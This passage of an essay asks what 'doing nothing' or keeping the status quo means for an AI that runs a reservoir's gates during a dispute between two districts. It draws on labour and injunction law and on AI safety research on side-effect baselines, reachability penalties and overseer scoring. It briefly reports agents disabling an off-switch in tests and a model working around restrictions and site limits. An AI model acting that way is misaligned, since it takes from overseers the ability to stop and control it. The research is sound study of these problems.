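Suppose the slow drift of 0.1 units a week from B to A goes on for half a year before B notices. The drift is so regular that both engineers could predict the next step, and once it has begun, no step requires discretion. If regularity and lack of discretion were the only tests, the drift would count as the status quo, and the AI could continue it until the vote.

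In *Wendt*, the NLRB reaffirmed another principle that would stop this. An employer can't justify a change by pointing to a practice it established alone, before its workers had a union. It could make any change it liked at that time, so the practice isn't evidence of what the workers accepted. Likewise, the AI's pattern isn't evidence of what the districts accepted if they had no say in it. This principle matters more for an AI than for most employers, because software can easily produce a regular, automatic pattern.

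Workers, however, can rely on the same history against the employer. If a company gave a raise every year before the union arrived, it has to keep giving one. Kaplan complained that this left an employer "damned if it does and damned if it does not". The majority saw no contradiction, because the employer cites its past practice to be excused from bargaining, while workers cite it to hold the employer to the existing terms of their jobs.

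Something similar seems right for an AI. If it has always given the districts two days' notice before changing their flow, they can expect it to keep doing so, even though nobody ordered it to. But a pattern can help one district at the other's expense. A's farmers might say that they had planned their planting around an extra 0.1 units a week. The labour cases don't settle this, because they are disputes between workers and the employer who set the pattern, whereas here the AI set the pattern and the dispute is between the districts. A's claim looks weak, since B never agreed to the drift, but the assembly could take the planting into account when it votes.

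### When no rule covers the event

Tecnocap, which makes metal lids for glass containers, had a contract that set three eight-hour shifts and let managers ask for adjustments "due to production requirements". From 2018 the company often lengthened the shifts, but almost never beyond ten and a quarter hours. In August 2020, after the contract had expired and while the company was bargaining over a new one, it put the whole workforce on twelve-hour shifts, five days a week, for seven weeks. It had never done this in the thirty years its workers had been unionized.

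A judge applying *Raytheon* saw the twelve-hour shifts as a continuation of past practice, since the company had long altered shifts to meet production needs. In the NLRB's *Tecnocap LLC* (2023), the Board disagreed. No rule set out when production required twelve hours rather than ten, or when the long shifts would end, so the workers could not have predicted them. The union had offered to tie shift length to the number of critical production lines, which everyone could have checked. The Board also held that when a contract expires, the company loses the discretion the contract gave it, along with any practice built on that discretion. The NLRB's *Board Revises Standard on Employers' Duty to Bargain* (2023) adds that unions would otherwise hesitate to grant such discretion at all.

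The judge's reading shows how easily any action can count as continuing a practice if the practice is described broadly. An AI could describe every gate setting it ever chose as "adjusting releases to meet demand", and a setting of 10 and 0 would fit that description too. The description has to be narrow enough to exclude some actions. And once someone has reserved the split for the assembly, the AI no longer has discretion over it, and its past use of that discretion doesn't justify continuing to use it.

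Suppose a chemical spill makes B's canal unusable in week 14. The 60 to 40 rule doesn't cover this. Sending B's 2.4 units to A would be a new decision about the split, even if it seemed efficient. The AI can still follow the part of the rule that gives A its 3.6 units, hold B's share in the reservoir, and ask what to do.

The law on disabled pupils deals with similar gaps. When parents and a school disagree about a child's education, the federal "stay-put" rule keeps the child in the "then-current educational placement" until the dispute ends, unless they agree otherwise. A pupil who finishes the last year of primary school during the dispute can't stay there, so courts have generally looked for the closest match to the old teaching and support at the next school.

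Schools also asked for an exception for dangerous pupils. In *Honig v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to read one into the law, but noted that a school could still suspend a pupil for up to ten school days and use that time to seek the parents' agreement or a court order. Congress later added limited exceptions, such as for pupils who bring weapons to school. An AI waiting for a decision could similarly be allowed to take short emergency measures and required to refer the matter to someone else at once.

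Labour law also has an emergency exception, for economic events that force an employer to act promptly. In *Tecnocap*, the NLRB noted that the company had not tried to use this exception for Covid-19, and that the company's stated reasons had in any case shifted from the virus to production.

Suppose the waterworks' practice was to release 10 units a week whatever the weather, so that no rule calls for a cut in the drought. The intake will then fail, but this is not yet an emergency in week 10, because the AI has seven and a half weeks to ask. Starting later means a deeper cut, though. To have 70 units left at week 20, the AI can release 8.75 units a week if it starts cutting in week 12, 8 if it starts in week 15, and only about 6.7 if it starts in week 17. It should therefore ask as soon as the drought begins, and say when and by how much it will cut releases if nobody has replied by then.

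## What counts as doing nothing for an AI that already runs things?

If nobody answers the AI's question about the drought, it could do nothing until somebody does. The inaction and stepwise inaction baselines also compare the AI's conduct with doing nothing. The meaning of "nothing" is obvious for a program that drafts emails, but the reservoir AI has been running the gates for weeks, and for it the word could mean at least six things. The first row of the table starts in week 0, and the others start in week 12, when the gates stand at 7 and 3 and the reservoir holds 92 units.

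| Meaning of "doing nothing" | What happens to the gates | Storage at week 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever installed the AI | The previous operator runs them, and may or may not cut releases in the drought | 60 with no cut, 100 if releases match the inflow from week 10 |
| Someone switches the AI off | They stay put, close or open, depending on the equipment | 60, 100 or nearly empty |
| The AI takes the no-op action every week | They stay at 7 and 3 | 60, after the intake fails in week 17.5 |
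| The AI follows a fixed fallback policy, here a standing drought rule | Total releases fall to the 6 units that flow in | 92 |
| The AI hands control to a person | The operator decides | At least 70 if the operator cuts releases to 8.75 or less straight away |
| The AI does what people expected of it | Releases fall enough to protect the intake, but the districts expect different splits | At least 70 |

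### Leaving the gates where they are

Whether the gates are frozen at 5 and 5, 6 and 4, or 7 and 3, they release a total of 10 units a week, so the intake fails in week 17.5, before the assembly votes.

The date does depend on the inflow. The reservoir starts the drought with 30 units more than the intake needs, so frozen gates last 30 ÷ (10 − inflow) weeks. They would keep the intake working until the vote only if the inflow stayed at 7 or more. If it fell to 4, the intake would fail in week 15. So whether it is safe to leave the gates alone depends on the weather, which the clerk could not have known when writing the instruction. (A real gate left in one position also lets out a little less water as the level drops. Holding releases at exactly 10 would take regular small adjustments, which is an odd way to do nothing.)

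Researchers treat the no-op as equivalent to switching the AI off for a step, but switching it off may not leave the gates where they are. Engineers decide whether a valve stays put, opens or closes when it loses its signal. If the reservoir's gates close, the districts get no water and the reservoir fills in under a week and a half and overflows, and if they open, it drains. The AI can also close the gates by sending nothing if the gate controller expects a new figure every week and treats a missing one as zero. Whoever built the dam or wrote the controller chose what the AI's inaction would do, probably without thinking about a dispute between districts.

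Lindner and colleagues argue that a baseline should represent a safe policy, one under which the AI harms neither its surroundings nor itself. A cleaning robot can safely stop where it is, but an AI driving on a highway can't. They think this is a particular problem for the stepwise baseline, because it assumes inaction from the previous state, when the car is already moving. They call the design of safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that researchers must solve before anyone can use penalties for change in such tasks.

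### Damage that would have happened anyway

An unsafe baseline is also a poor standard for judging an agent's actions. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point would cause a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash.

The reservoir AI could escape a penalty in the same way. Suppose that in week 15 it flushes silt through the intake and ruins the filters. If the baseline is frozen gates, the intake would have stopped working two and a half weeks later anyway, so the penalty covers only that time. But if the AI would otherwise have cut releases in time, the filters would have lasted for years.

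Krakovna and colleagues suggest that following the road would be a better inaction baseline for the car, though they add that this is hard to define independently of the task. Following the road also takes a lot of steering, so "inaction" here would mean competent, uneventful driving.

Lindner and colleagues describe a different failure, in which the agent does too little. In some environments, any action, however small, leads to a world very unlike the one where the agent did nothing, so every action gets a large penalty. The agent then does best by never acting, unless the penalty is given a small weight, which may not be enough to prevent serious damage. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, but a single reduction can take the agent from idle to dangerous.

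Better forecasting makes this worse, because an AI that could trace how each gate setting affects planting, prices and next year's harvest would find large differences from the baseline whatever it did. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world in less detail, but Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Small actions can still change things that appear in a coarse description, such as the weather, and an advanced AI may need to change how it describes the world to predict it better.

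Their example of a chemical plant shows what can happen when "doing nothing" means shutting down. The AI gets more reward the faster the plant produces, and a penalty for releasing more waste, by mass, than an idle plant would. It therefore looks for the reaction that makes the most product with the least mass of waste, even if that waste is toxic and a heavier kind would have been harmless. If the penalty weight is high, the AI stops production. No penalty weight gives the owners what they want, which is production without toxic waste.

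### Fixing the fallback in advance

Lindner and colleagues say that one way to get a safe baseline is to have experts design a policy they know to be safe, but they warn that this takes time and isn't always possible. It seems possible at the reservoir, where engineers could write a drought rule that limits releases to the inflow whenever the inflow drops below 8 units. The AI would follow this rule whenever it lacked authority to do anything else. From week 12, the rule would hold storage at 92 units.

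The engineers would have to write the rule before any dispute began. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, a contract fixes the no-op in advance and assigns each action its own safe default, a version that serves the same purpose while committing to as little as possible. The default for sending an email is to save a draft, for paying an invoice it is to draft the payment for approval, and for deleting a database table it is to log the proposed change without making it. If an action looks too risky for the agent's remaining budget, the system blocks it, replaces it with the default or asks a person.

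These defaults work when nothing gets worse while a person reads the draft. Following the database example, the default for "cut releases to 6 units" would be to log the proposed cut and leave the gates alone. The AI would then have an accurate log, but the intake would be lost because the cut was not made.

The paper's pricing formula handles the cut better, at least under some assumptions. The charge for an action *a* is

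c(a) = ρ(loss if the agent takes a, then follows π⁺) − ρ(loss if the agent takes the safe default, then follows π⁺)

Here ρ turns an uncertain loss into a single number, and π⁺ is the policy the agent follows afterwards. If the action reduces risk, the result is negative and the agent incurs no penalty.

Suppose that a failed intake loses 100 points, each unit withheld from the districts loses 1, and the drought is certain to last. In week 10, the AI proposes cutting releases from 10 to 6, and the default is to leave the gates alone for the week. If π⁺ leaves the gates wherever they stand, the cut lasts until the vote and loses 40 points, while the default loses 100 because the intake fails. The AI therefore receives no penalty for the cut. But if π⁺ makes the cut next week whenever the AI hasn't already made it, the default loses only 36 points, so cutting now carries a penalty of 4. The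 same penalty applies every week until week 17, the last week when the cut can still save the intake. This penalty would discourage the AI from cutting early, although an early cut leaves more room for error if the drought gets worse.

So the contract has to specify both what the AI does instead of a proposed action and what happens afterwards. The paper acknowledges that the charge has a definite value only after someone has fixed the default, the later policy, the measure of risk, the range of activity the contract covers and the set of models used to predict the results.

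### Who is worse off than under the reference action?

An average can hide the people who lose from a decision, which is B's complaint about the AI's pursuit of total harvest. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count those losses by comparing an action with a reference action that the designer chooses in advance. They define the harm rate as the probability that a person does worse under the chosen action *a* than under the reference *a′*:

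HR(x; a, a′) = Pr(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x)

Y is the person's outcome, and x describes their present situation. The method subtracts a multiple of the harm rate from the outcome, then trains the AI on the result.

The paper's opening example has four patients who can receive surgery or medication at each of two stages. Operating on everyone at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Operating only at the first stage lowers the total to 29 and cuts the harm rate from a half to a quarter.

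Li and colleagues also tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with one of four drug combinations as the reference. A policy trained only for good average outcomes had an estimated harm rate of about 27%. Their method cut this to 6.5–13%, depending on the settings, but also lowered the estimated outcome by 6–19%. Nobody can observe the same patient under two treatments at once, so they had to assume how closely the two outcomes were related, and they tried three assumptions.

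At the reservoir, the reference split determines which district counts as harmed. If the reference is 5 for each district, keeping the gates at 7 for A and 3 for B harms B. If the reference is 7 and 3, giving water back to B harms A. Choosing the reference in advance stops either district from changing it later, but doesn't make it fair.

A fixed reference action also works badly in the drought. If the reference is to release 10 units every week, a cut to 6 gives the districts less water that week than the reference would have. The harm measure counts this loss immediately, even though the cut keeps the intake working. Li and colleagues allow designers to use a reference policy instead, which can specify a different action for each situation. If the drought rule is the reference, the measure counts no harm when the AI follows the rule, but it does count harm when the AI gives B less than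 its share under the rule. An AI with continuing duties therefore needs a policy as its reference.

### Calling in an operator

The AI could also hand control of the gates to a person. Such a handover is hard in a self-driving car on a winding road, where the driver may have only a second or two to take over. At the reservoir there are weeks to spare, and a competent operator who arrives in week 12 can still save the intake with a moderate cut.

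But the operator needs instructions too. If the clerk tells them to keep the status quo, they must choose among the same four readings as the AI, and an operator who lives in district A may find 7 and 3 natural. They may also be out of practice if the AI has run the gates for ten years. Handing over control therefore works better for total releases, which most competent operators would handle in much the same way, than for the split, which may depend on who is on duty.

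The AI also needs a setting to use until someone arrives. The shutdown timer in OpenAI's *Model Spec* stops an agent's work until someone confirms a new scope, but it doesn't specify what that setting should be. If the timer ran out on a Friday evening and nobody checked until Monday, the gates would stay wherever they were. That would do little damage at the reservoir, but the same timer on the controls of a chemical plant might do a great deal.

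### What people expected the AI to do

Driving suggests another definition of doing nothing, which is behaving as other people expect. Commuters expect other drivers to drive normally, so normal driving hardly counts as affecting them, but a driver who faints at the wheel affects them a lot. Two other definitions don't match how people talk about driving. If doing nothing means that the other drivers stop controlling their cars, the comparison is with a road full of wrecks, and everyone who drives normally has an enormous effect on a commuter. If it means that they never left home, the comparison is with empty roads, and the other drivers have a large effect because they stop the commuter from driving at 120 miles an hour.

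Using expectations as the baseline also avoids having to decide when inaction started. A simulated agent's episode has a first step from which to imagine it doing nothing, but a driver's life has no obvious starting point. There is also no obvious one for an AI that has run a reservoir for ten years, through several software updates.

But an expected course of events is just as imaginary as the others, and the designer has to get it from people, who may disagree or be unsure what they expected. Someone surprised by a neighbour's behaviour may decide a moment later that they should have seen it coming. Such expectations would be hard to turn into a formula, and an AI that estimated them for itself would have a lot of room for judgment.

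Both districts at the reservoir expect to have water in week 18, so an AI that did what people expected would protect the intake. But A may expect to keep getting 7 units, while B expects to get some of its water back, so their expectations don't determine the split. The AI's own conduct could also change these expectations, since people who get 7 units a week for long enough will come to expect it. If the waterworks published a drought rule before the dispute, people would at least know what to expect from the AI in a drought.

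### Training an agent to stop

An agent can also learn to do nothing even when nobody chose inaction as its fallback. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained small language models to act as agents on tasks such as system administration and customer service. They rewarded the models for completing a task and penalized specific bad moves, such as acting before checking a required condition or repeating a request that someone had just refused. When they removed the reward and kept only the penalty, task success fell to zero in every training run. The easiest way to avoid the penalty was to do nothing, which Li and Shi call the *inaction trap*.

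With both signals, the agents stayed active. In a test on real command-line tasks, harmful actions fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per attempt, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. The model rarely finished these tasks under either kind of training, so the test shows that it did less damage but doesn't show that it got better at the tasks.

The reservoir AI could have the same problem if its designers removed all its rewards during the wait but kept the penalty. If "no action" meant frozen gates, the AI would learn to leave them frozen while the water level fell. The designers should therefore remove only the reward for the split and keep a reward for a working intake.

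Li and Shi also advise designers to penalize only actions, never omissions, because an agent can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps. This advice is harder to apply to an AI with a continuing duty. At the reservoir, for example, the most serious failure is an omission. Rewarding the AI for each week in which the intake works would address this without penalizing idleness, so the AI could still do nothing in weeks when nothing needs doing.

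### What developers tell their models to do when unsure

The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. First, an agent may misunderstand its task or follow malicious instructions hidden in a website. To prevent this, it should identify which actions depend most on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions where appropriate. Second, it may understand the task but carry it out badly. To prevent this, it should control side effects, stay within bounds and say when it is uncertain. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that when instructions leave gaps, an agent should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world.

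The first piece of advice works well for the clerk's message. The split depends heavily on what the clerk meant by "status quo", so the AI should ask. Total releases are harder to settle. An AI could reasonably see a 40% cut as a large side effect to avoid, or see the loss of the intake as the side effect and the cut as a detail it should fill in. The choice depends on what the AI counts as doing nothing.

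*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) asks Claude not to undermine people with the proper authority when they tell it to stop an action, even if Claude is confident in its own reasoning. Claude can still object before complying. For example, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then fix it the user's way. Under this guidance, if someone with authority tells the reservoir AI in week 12 to stop adjusting the gates, the AI should warn them that releases will stay at 10 units a week and that the intake will fail in week 17.5, and then stop.

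The constitution generally favours good judgment over strict rules, but it treats rules as more sensible when mistakes are very costly, when an AI's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate it. The first and last conditions clearly apply to a reservoir whose intake may fail and whose two districts both want more water. This is a good reason to give an AI a fixed fallback while it waits for a decision, instead of letting it work out each week what "doing nothing" means.

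An AI won't necessarily follow a written rule. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions that nobody intended, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

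Cutting off access works even if the model ignores its instructions. The waterworks could take a similar precaution by building the fallback into the gate controller. The controller would block total releases above the drought rule's limit, and would apply the rule by itself if the AI stopped sending commands or was switched off. The intake would then no longer fail if the AI did nothing. But whoever programs the controller would still have to enter a split for the weeks before the vote.

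## Should the AI preserve a state of the world or the group's options?

Any split that the engineers enter for the weeks before the vote will suit one district better than the other. The assembly can reverse a gate setting within a week, but it can't quickly refill an empty reservoir. So the AI could be instructed to preserve every option the assembly might choose in week 20, rather than the current state of things, even if that requires changing something now.

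### What courts try to keep open

In a 2026 article on preliminary injunctions, Bray sets existing doctrine aside and asks what judges can use these orders for. An order can protect the court's final options, such as by stopping a defendant from tearing down the house in dispute. It can show the parties how the judge is thinking, which may lead them to settle. It can also deliver the final result sooner. Bray considers protecting the court's options the main function, because courts rarely have another way to do it. A judge who only wants a faster result can hold the trial sooner.

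If a court does nothing, it may lose an option, and the harm depends on how valuable that option is and how likely the court is to need it. If a company sues to protect a trade secret, for example, an order that comes after the secret is out is useless. Issuing an order can harm the defendant and outsiders. Bray counts only harm that the final judgment can't repair, so if one side posts a bond that covers a loss, the judge can ignore that loss. Judges should also consider what they may learn later. Since they can revise preliminary orders, Bray wants them to set time limits, name the events that would make them reconsider, and then review the order.

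Preserving options requires less guessing about the final decision than the usual tests do. Bray quotes a judge in a logging case where both sides agreed that, without an order, loggers would cut more than 1,600 acres, although it was much harder to say who would win. Engineers from A and B could also agree that storage will fall to 60 units by week 20, however they expect the vote to go. The comparison with an AI is loose in one respect, because a court protects its own options and the AI would be protecting the group's.

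Suppose the assembly might want a reserve of at least 80 units at week 20, in case the drought lasts. In week 12, with 92 units left, the AI can protect that option by cutting total releases from 10 units a week to 7.5. If it starts in week 15, it has to cut them to 6, and if it starts in week 18, it has to close the gates altogether. The districts lose 20 units in each case, but a later start concentrates the loss in fewer weeks.

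The advantage of waiting is that it may rain. But if the AI holds back water in week 12 and the drought has ended by week 15, it can release the water then. Bray's advice therefore seems to favour a small early cut that somebody reviews every week or two.

### When both choices are equally reversible

Brooks, in *Rethinking Preliminary Remedies* (2023), would have courts stop weighing harms and the public interest at this stage, because lawmakers already weighed them when they wrote the law. What makes a preliminary hearing different, Brooks argues, is that the judge will get to decide again. The judge should therefore consider only who is likely to win and each order's *option value*, meaning how much room it leaves to change course. Order X is better than order Y if

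p · Ω_Y > (1 − p) · Ω_X

Here p is the probability that the court will choose X in the end. Ω_X and Ω_Y are the shares of each order's effects that will be irreversible by then.

In Brooks's example, a prisoner facing execution offers a new argument against the death penalty, and the judge sees a 40% chance of eventually accepting it. Brooks supposes that 5% of the effects of delaying the execution for a year would be permanent, such as the cost of another year in prison, while 100% of the effects of going ahead would be permanent. The left side is then 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 and the right side is 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03, so the judge should order the delay.

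Rearranging the formula shows that X is better whenever p is greater than Ω_X ÷ (Ω_X + Ω_Y), which here is just under 5%, so the judge only has to know whether p is above that threshold. If the two shares are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the judge has to decide who is more likely to be right. Brooks illustrates this with Yogi, a 575-pound bear whose owner's neighbours went to court to have it removed. Moving Yogi away for a tenth of the relevant period would deprive the owner of about a tenth of the bear's company, and letting Yogi stay would expose the neighbours to about a tenth of the risk. Option value cancels out, so Brooks would have the court decide the merits.

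The reservoir involves both kinds of choice. If the AI lets the water fall, the reserve at week 20 is entirely lost, whereas only a fifth of the effects of cutting releases might be permanent. In that case, the AI should cut releases if there is more than a one in six chance that the assembly will want the reserve. It could judge whether the chance is that high without knowing much about the members' views.

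The split of water between the districts is more like the bear case. The AI can reset the gates after the vote whichever split it uses now, and the losing district loses roughly the same share of what is at stake with each week of waiting. This puts the threshold near 50%, so the AI would have to predict the vote, which it shouldn't do. Bray would have a judge do nothing if the court's options are safe enough without an order, but the AI would again have to decide what counts as doing nothing. The AI can therefore use option value to help decide how much water to release, but usually not to decide who should get it.

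### Measuring the loss of options

Between 2018 and 2020, AI researchers developed formulas for how many options an agent's actions destroy. Krakovna and colleagues start with the reachability of a state y from a state x:

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and "max" means that the agent uses the best policy for getting there. The discount γ is at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. If γ is 1, R is the probability that the agent ever gets there under that policy.

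They then compare the present state, s, with the baseline state, s′, in three ways:

- Unreachability: d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)
- Relative reachability: d(s; s′) = (1/n) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)
- Attainable utility: d(s; s′) = (1/m) · Σᵣ |Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s)|

Relative reachability averages the losses over all n possible states x, and the "max" with 0 means that gains don't count. Attainable utility replaces the states with m possible goals, each written as a reward function r, and Vᵣ is the most reward that the agent could collect from a state if r were its goal. The vertical bars make gains count as much as losses. (A designer can switch these choices, and count gains in relative reachability or ignore them in attainable utility.)

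Unreachability can't distinguish small irreversible changes from large ones, since the baseline state is unreachable whether one vase is broken or a hundred. That is why it failed the Box test, in which the shortest route required irreversibly pushing a box into a corner. Agents using unreachability scored 0, the same as an agent with no penalty, while agents using the other two measures scored close to the maximum of 1. A box stuck in the corner rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else, so the penalty for that route was larger under these measures.

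The same thing could happen at the reservoir. Once the drought has killed one of B's orchards, the AI can't restore the first day's state, so an AI that used unreachability would have no reason to save the second orchard.

### Counting the assembly's options

Suppose the assembly could choose one of three splits (5 and 5, 6 and 4, or 7 and 3) or a reserve of at least 80 units at week 20. Let these four outcomes be the only states in the formula for relative reachability, and let γ be 1. If total releases stay at 10, storage is 60 units when the assembly meets. The AI can still set the gates to any of the three splits, assuming engineers can repair the intake, but the 80-unit reserve is no longer possible.

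On the first day, all four outcomes were reachable. Measured from the starting state, the loss is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4, or 1/4. In the inaction baseline, storage is also 60 units at week 20, so the reserve is just as unreachable there and the loss is 0. Other baselines also give one answer or the other:

| Baseline | Baseline storage at week 20 | Measured loss of options |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 100 | 1/4 |
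| Inaction since week 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction, with the gates left alone | 60 | 0 |
| A drought rule that starts in week 12 | 92 | 1/4 |
| A human operator who matches releases to the inflow from week 10 | 100 | 1/4 |

Preserving options therefore still requires choosing a baseline. If nobody can repair the intake, the three splits are gone too, and the loss measured from the starting state rises to 1. The loss measured from the inaction baseline is still 0, even though the assembly has no options left.

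The last row resembles a proposal from a 2021 blog post by Kosoy, which Marklund and colleagues describe. The proposal compares an agent with one that always leaves the decision to a human. This standard is attractive for a waiting AI, but it depends on what the human would have done. Lawyers face the same difficulty, and Bray remarks in a footnote that harm can be assessed against multiple baselines.

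The formula also registers the loss too late. Until week 18, the AI could still collect 80 units by closing the gates and giving the districts nothing, so the formula counts the reserve as reachable and shows no loss from any baseline. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a discount accounts for how long it takes to reach a state, but not what must be given up to get there. An AI using this measure could let the reservoir fall for eight weeks without a penalty and leave the assembly with an option that nobody would want to use.

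### Why not just keep as many options as possible?

The AI might avoid the baseline by simply trying to keep as many outcomes as it can within reach. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tried a version of this. They argued that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A broken vase, for example, can't hold flowers. They therefore gave the agent an extra reward for being able to do possible future tasks:

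extra reward = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i, and Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do that task from state s. In the paper's setup, each task is to reach one particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and a small number before that. β sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one.

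This reintroduced interference. In the Sushi test, the agent took the dish off the conveyor belt in every episode, because no future task could involve the dish once the person had eaten it. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by adding an imaginary second agent that follows a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing, for as long as the real agent has been working. Both agents then attempt the future task. The real agent gets credit only when both have finished, so Vᵢ becomes γ raised to the slower agent's number of steps. If doing nothing would have made a task impossible, the real agent gains nothing by keeping it possible. With this change, the agent no longer took the sushi off the belt.

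The results were promising, though the boards were small. On boards where the agent could collect coins faster by pushing boxes into spots where they got stuck, an agent using an exact version of the method went around the boxes and caused no side effects, while an agent with no extra reward caused two. The exact version ran out of memory on a slightly larger board. An approximate version caused about one side effect per episode there, compared with three for the agent with no extra reward.

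Krakovna and colleagues intended the baseline policy to represent what happens by default, not what is safe, and left the choice of policy to later work. At the reservoir, doing nothing loses the reserve, so with that baseline the method would give the AI no credit for saving it. Without a baseline policy, the AI would get the credit, but it would also have a reason to stop A's farmers from cutting down an orchard to plant maize, since a standing orchard leaves more options open. The assembly needs a baseline that accepts people's own decisions but not the damage from the drought, and a policy of doing nothing accepts both because both would have happened anyway. The proof that the method avoids interference also covers only worlds without chance, so it does not apply to a reservoir that depends on unpredictable rainfall.

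More recent work has extended these penalties to language models but kept the baseline. In 2026, Overman and Bayati based the penalty on scores from several overseers, which may be smaller AI models, instead of on the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a designated baseline action. The weight on the penalty rises after a harmful result and falls slightly after a harmless one. When a stronger model tried to do harm in tests on software tasks, weaker overseers kept its violations close to a chosen limit. This limit applies to the average over many actions, so it suits a coding agent better than an AI guarding a reserve that it can lose only once.

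### Whose options count?

All three measures of deviation depend on what the *agent* can reach, and the agent's options can conflict with those of the people it works for. This is why some agents in the off-switch test disabled the switch when the penalty used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. They lost none of their own options by staying on, although people lost the ability to stop them.

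When Krakovna and colleagues also penalized gains, the agents left the switch alone, but an AI that saved the reserve would then receive a penalty of 1/4 against the inaction baseline. Whether the agents left the switch alone also depended on how it worked, since the results differed in another test where the switch froze the agent in place instead of ending the episode.

As long as the assembly acts only through the AI, and the AI obeys, the assembly and the AI have much the same options. But if the AI stopped taking orders from the clerk, the formula would show no loss, because the AI could still set the gates to any split. The assembly can reach an outcome only if enough members could vote for it and somebody would then carry it out. An option-preserving AI should therefore also protect the assembly's ability to meet, to get accurate information, to switch the AI off and to run the gates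 without it.

Some researchers have tried to measure other people's options directly. *Be Considerate* (2021) adds a reward for leaving other agents able to start the things they may want to do, and designers can weight this by person and by activity. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses *non-obstruction*, which requires that switching an AI on leaves people no less able to pursue any of a chosen set of goals. Non-obstruction rightly concerns people's options, but it compares the world with the AI on to the world with it off. If the gates freeze when the AI is off, the reserve is lost in that world too.

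Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, avoids that comparison by defining harm in advance. In a small simulated world, an agent can bring people water or work on its own task. Suppose someone asks for water, the only water is poisoned, and two steps remain. If the agent spends one step on its own task, nobody is hurt yet, but too little time remains to replace the water and serve it. Balogh grades each action by the least harm that the agent can still guarantee afterwards, with higher scores meaning less harm. The delay scores 0.2, and replacing the water at once scores 1. When Balogh removed this look-ahead, agents caused harm they could have avoided.

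Leaving the gates alone in week 12 is a similar delay, harmless that week but damaging later. The waterworks could list a failed intake as a harm, and the AI would then protect the intake without needing a baseline. This wouldn't work for the split, because the districts disagree about whether B is being harmed or A is getting its fair share.

### Which options are worth their cost?

The score of 1/4 depends on how the options are listed. If the list includes splits in steps of half a unit, there are five splits and one reserve, and losing the reserve removes 1/6 of the options. If the assembly can combine each of the original three splits with a reserve or no reserve, there are six options, and losing the reserve removes half of them. A district that didn't want the AI to hold back water could make the reserve look trivial by adding more splits.

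Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight learned from human feedback, since people care about some states far more than others. But an average can still hide a serious loss. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) notes that when an AI adds up effects on many goals, large gains in some can seem to justify losing others completely. Balogh instead uses the score of whoever would be worst off. That would prevent many benefits to A from outweighing a serious loss to B, but it would also let one badly placed farmer determine what happens to everyone's water.

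Sometimes the AI can't preserve every option. Suppose A's orchards die if A gets less than 5.5 units of water a week, and B's die if B gets less than 2.5. Keeping both alive takes 8 units a week, but from week 12 the AI can release only 7.5 a week and still have 80 units left for the vote. At the present proportions, B would get 2.25 of those and lose its orchards. The effects of a split are therefore not always reversible, and an AI that cuts everyone's water by the same percentage may close off one of the assembly's choices.

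Bray advises judges to look for an order that is good enough, not one that prevents every possible harm. If the AI releases 8 units a week, both orchards survive and 76 units remain at week 20. Under the formula, this counts as losing the reserve entirely, but members who wanted a cushion against the drought might be content with 76. If they need 80 because the town's supply depends on it, the AI has to know that before it chooses.

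Bray also says that a court should refuse an order if the claim behind it raises no serious question. The AI could apply a similar test and protect only outcomes that a member has formally proposed, which is easy to check and doesn't require forecasting the vote. If it still can't keep all of these outcomes possible, the AI should tell the clerk in week 12 which proposals conflict, how much water each needs, and when each will stop being possible.

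## Is any baseline neutral, and who should choose it?

An AI that keeps to a baseline until the vote probably doesn't stay neutral between A and B, even if it seems to, because any baseline affects where the water goes. In week 12 the reservoir holds 92 units, and another 48 will flow in before the vote if the drought lasts. Those 140 units can go to A, go to B or stay behind the dam.

| What the AI keeps to from week 12 | Released to A | Released to B | Left at week 20 |
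|---|---|---|---|
| The gates as they stand, 7 and 3 | 56 | 24 | 60 |
| The last uncontested split, 6 and 4 | 48 | 32 | 60 |
| The first day's split, 5 and 5 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| The first day's water level | 20, if the districts share equally | 20 | 100 |

Every row adds up to 140, so a baseline can give one party more only by giving another less. Keeping the gates at 7 and 3 favours A, and 5 and 5 favours B. A full reservoir favours whoever needs water after the vote over both districts. The 6 and 4 split looks like a compromise, but A gets 8 units less than under the first row and B gets 8 less than under the third, so both can complain. (In the first three rows the intake also fails in week 17.5, which favours nobody.)

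### Mistaking an arrangement for nature

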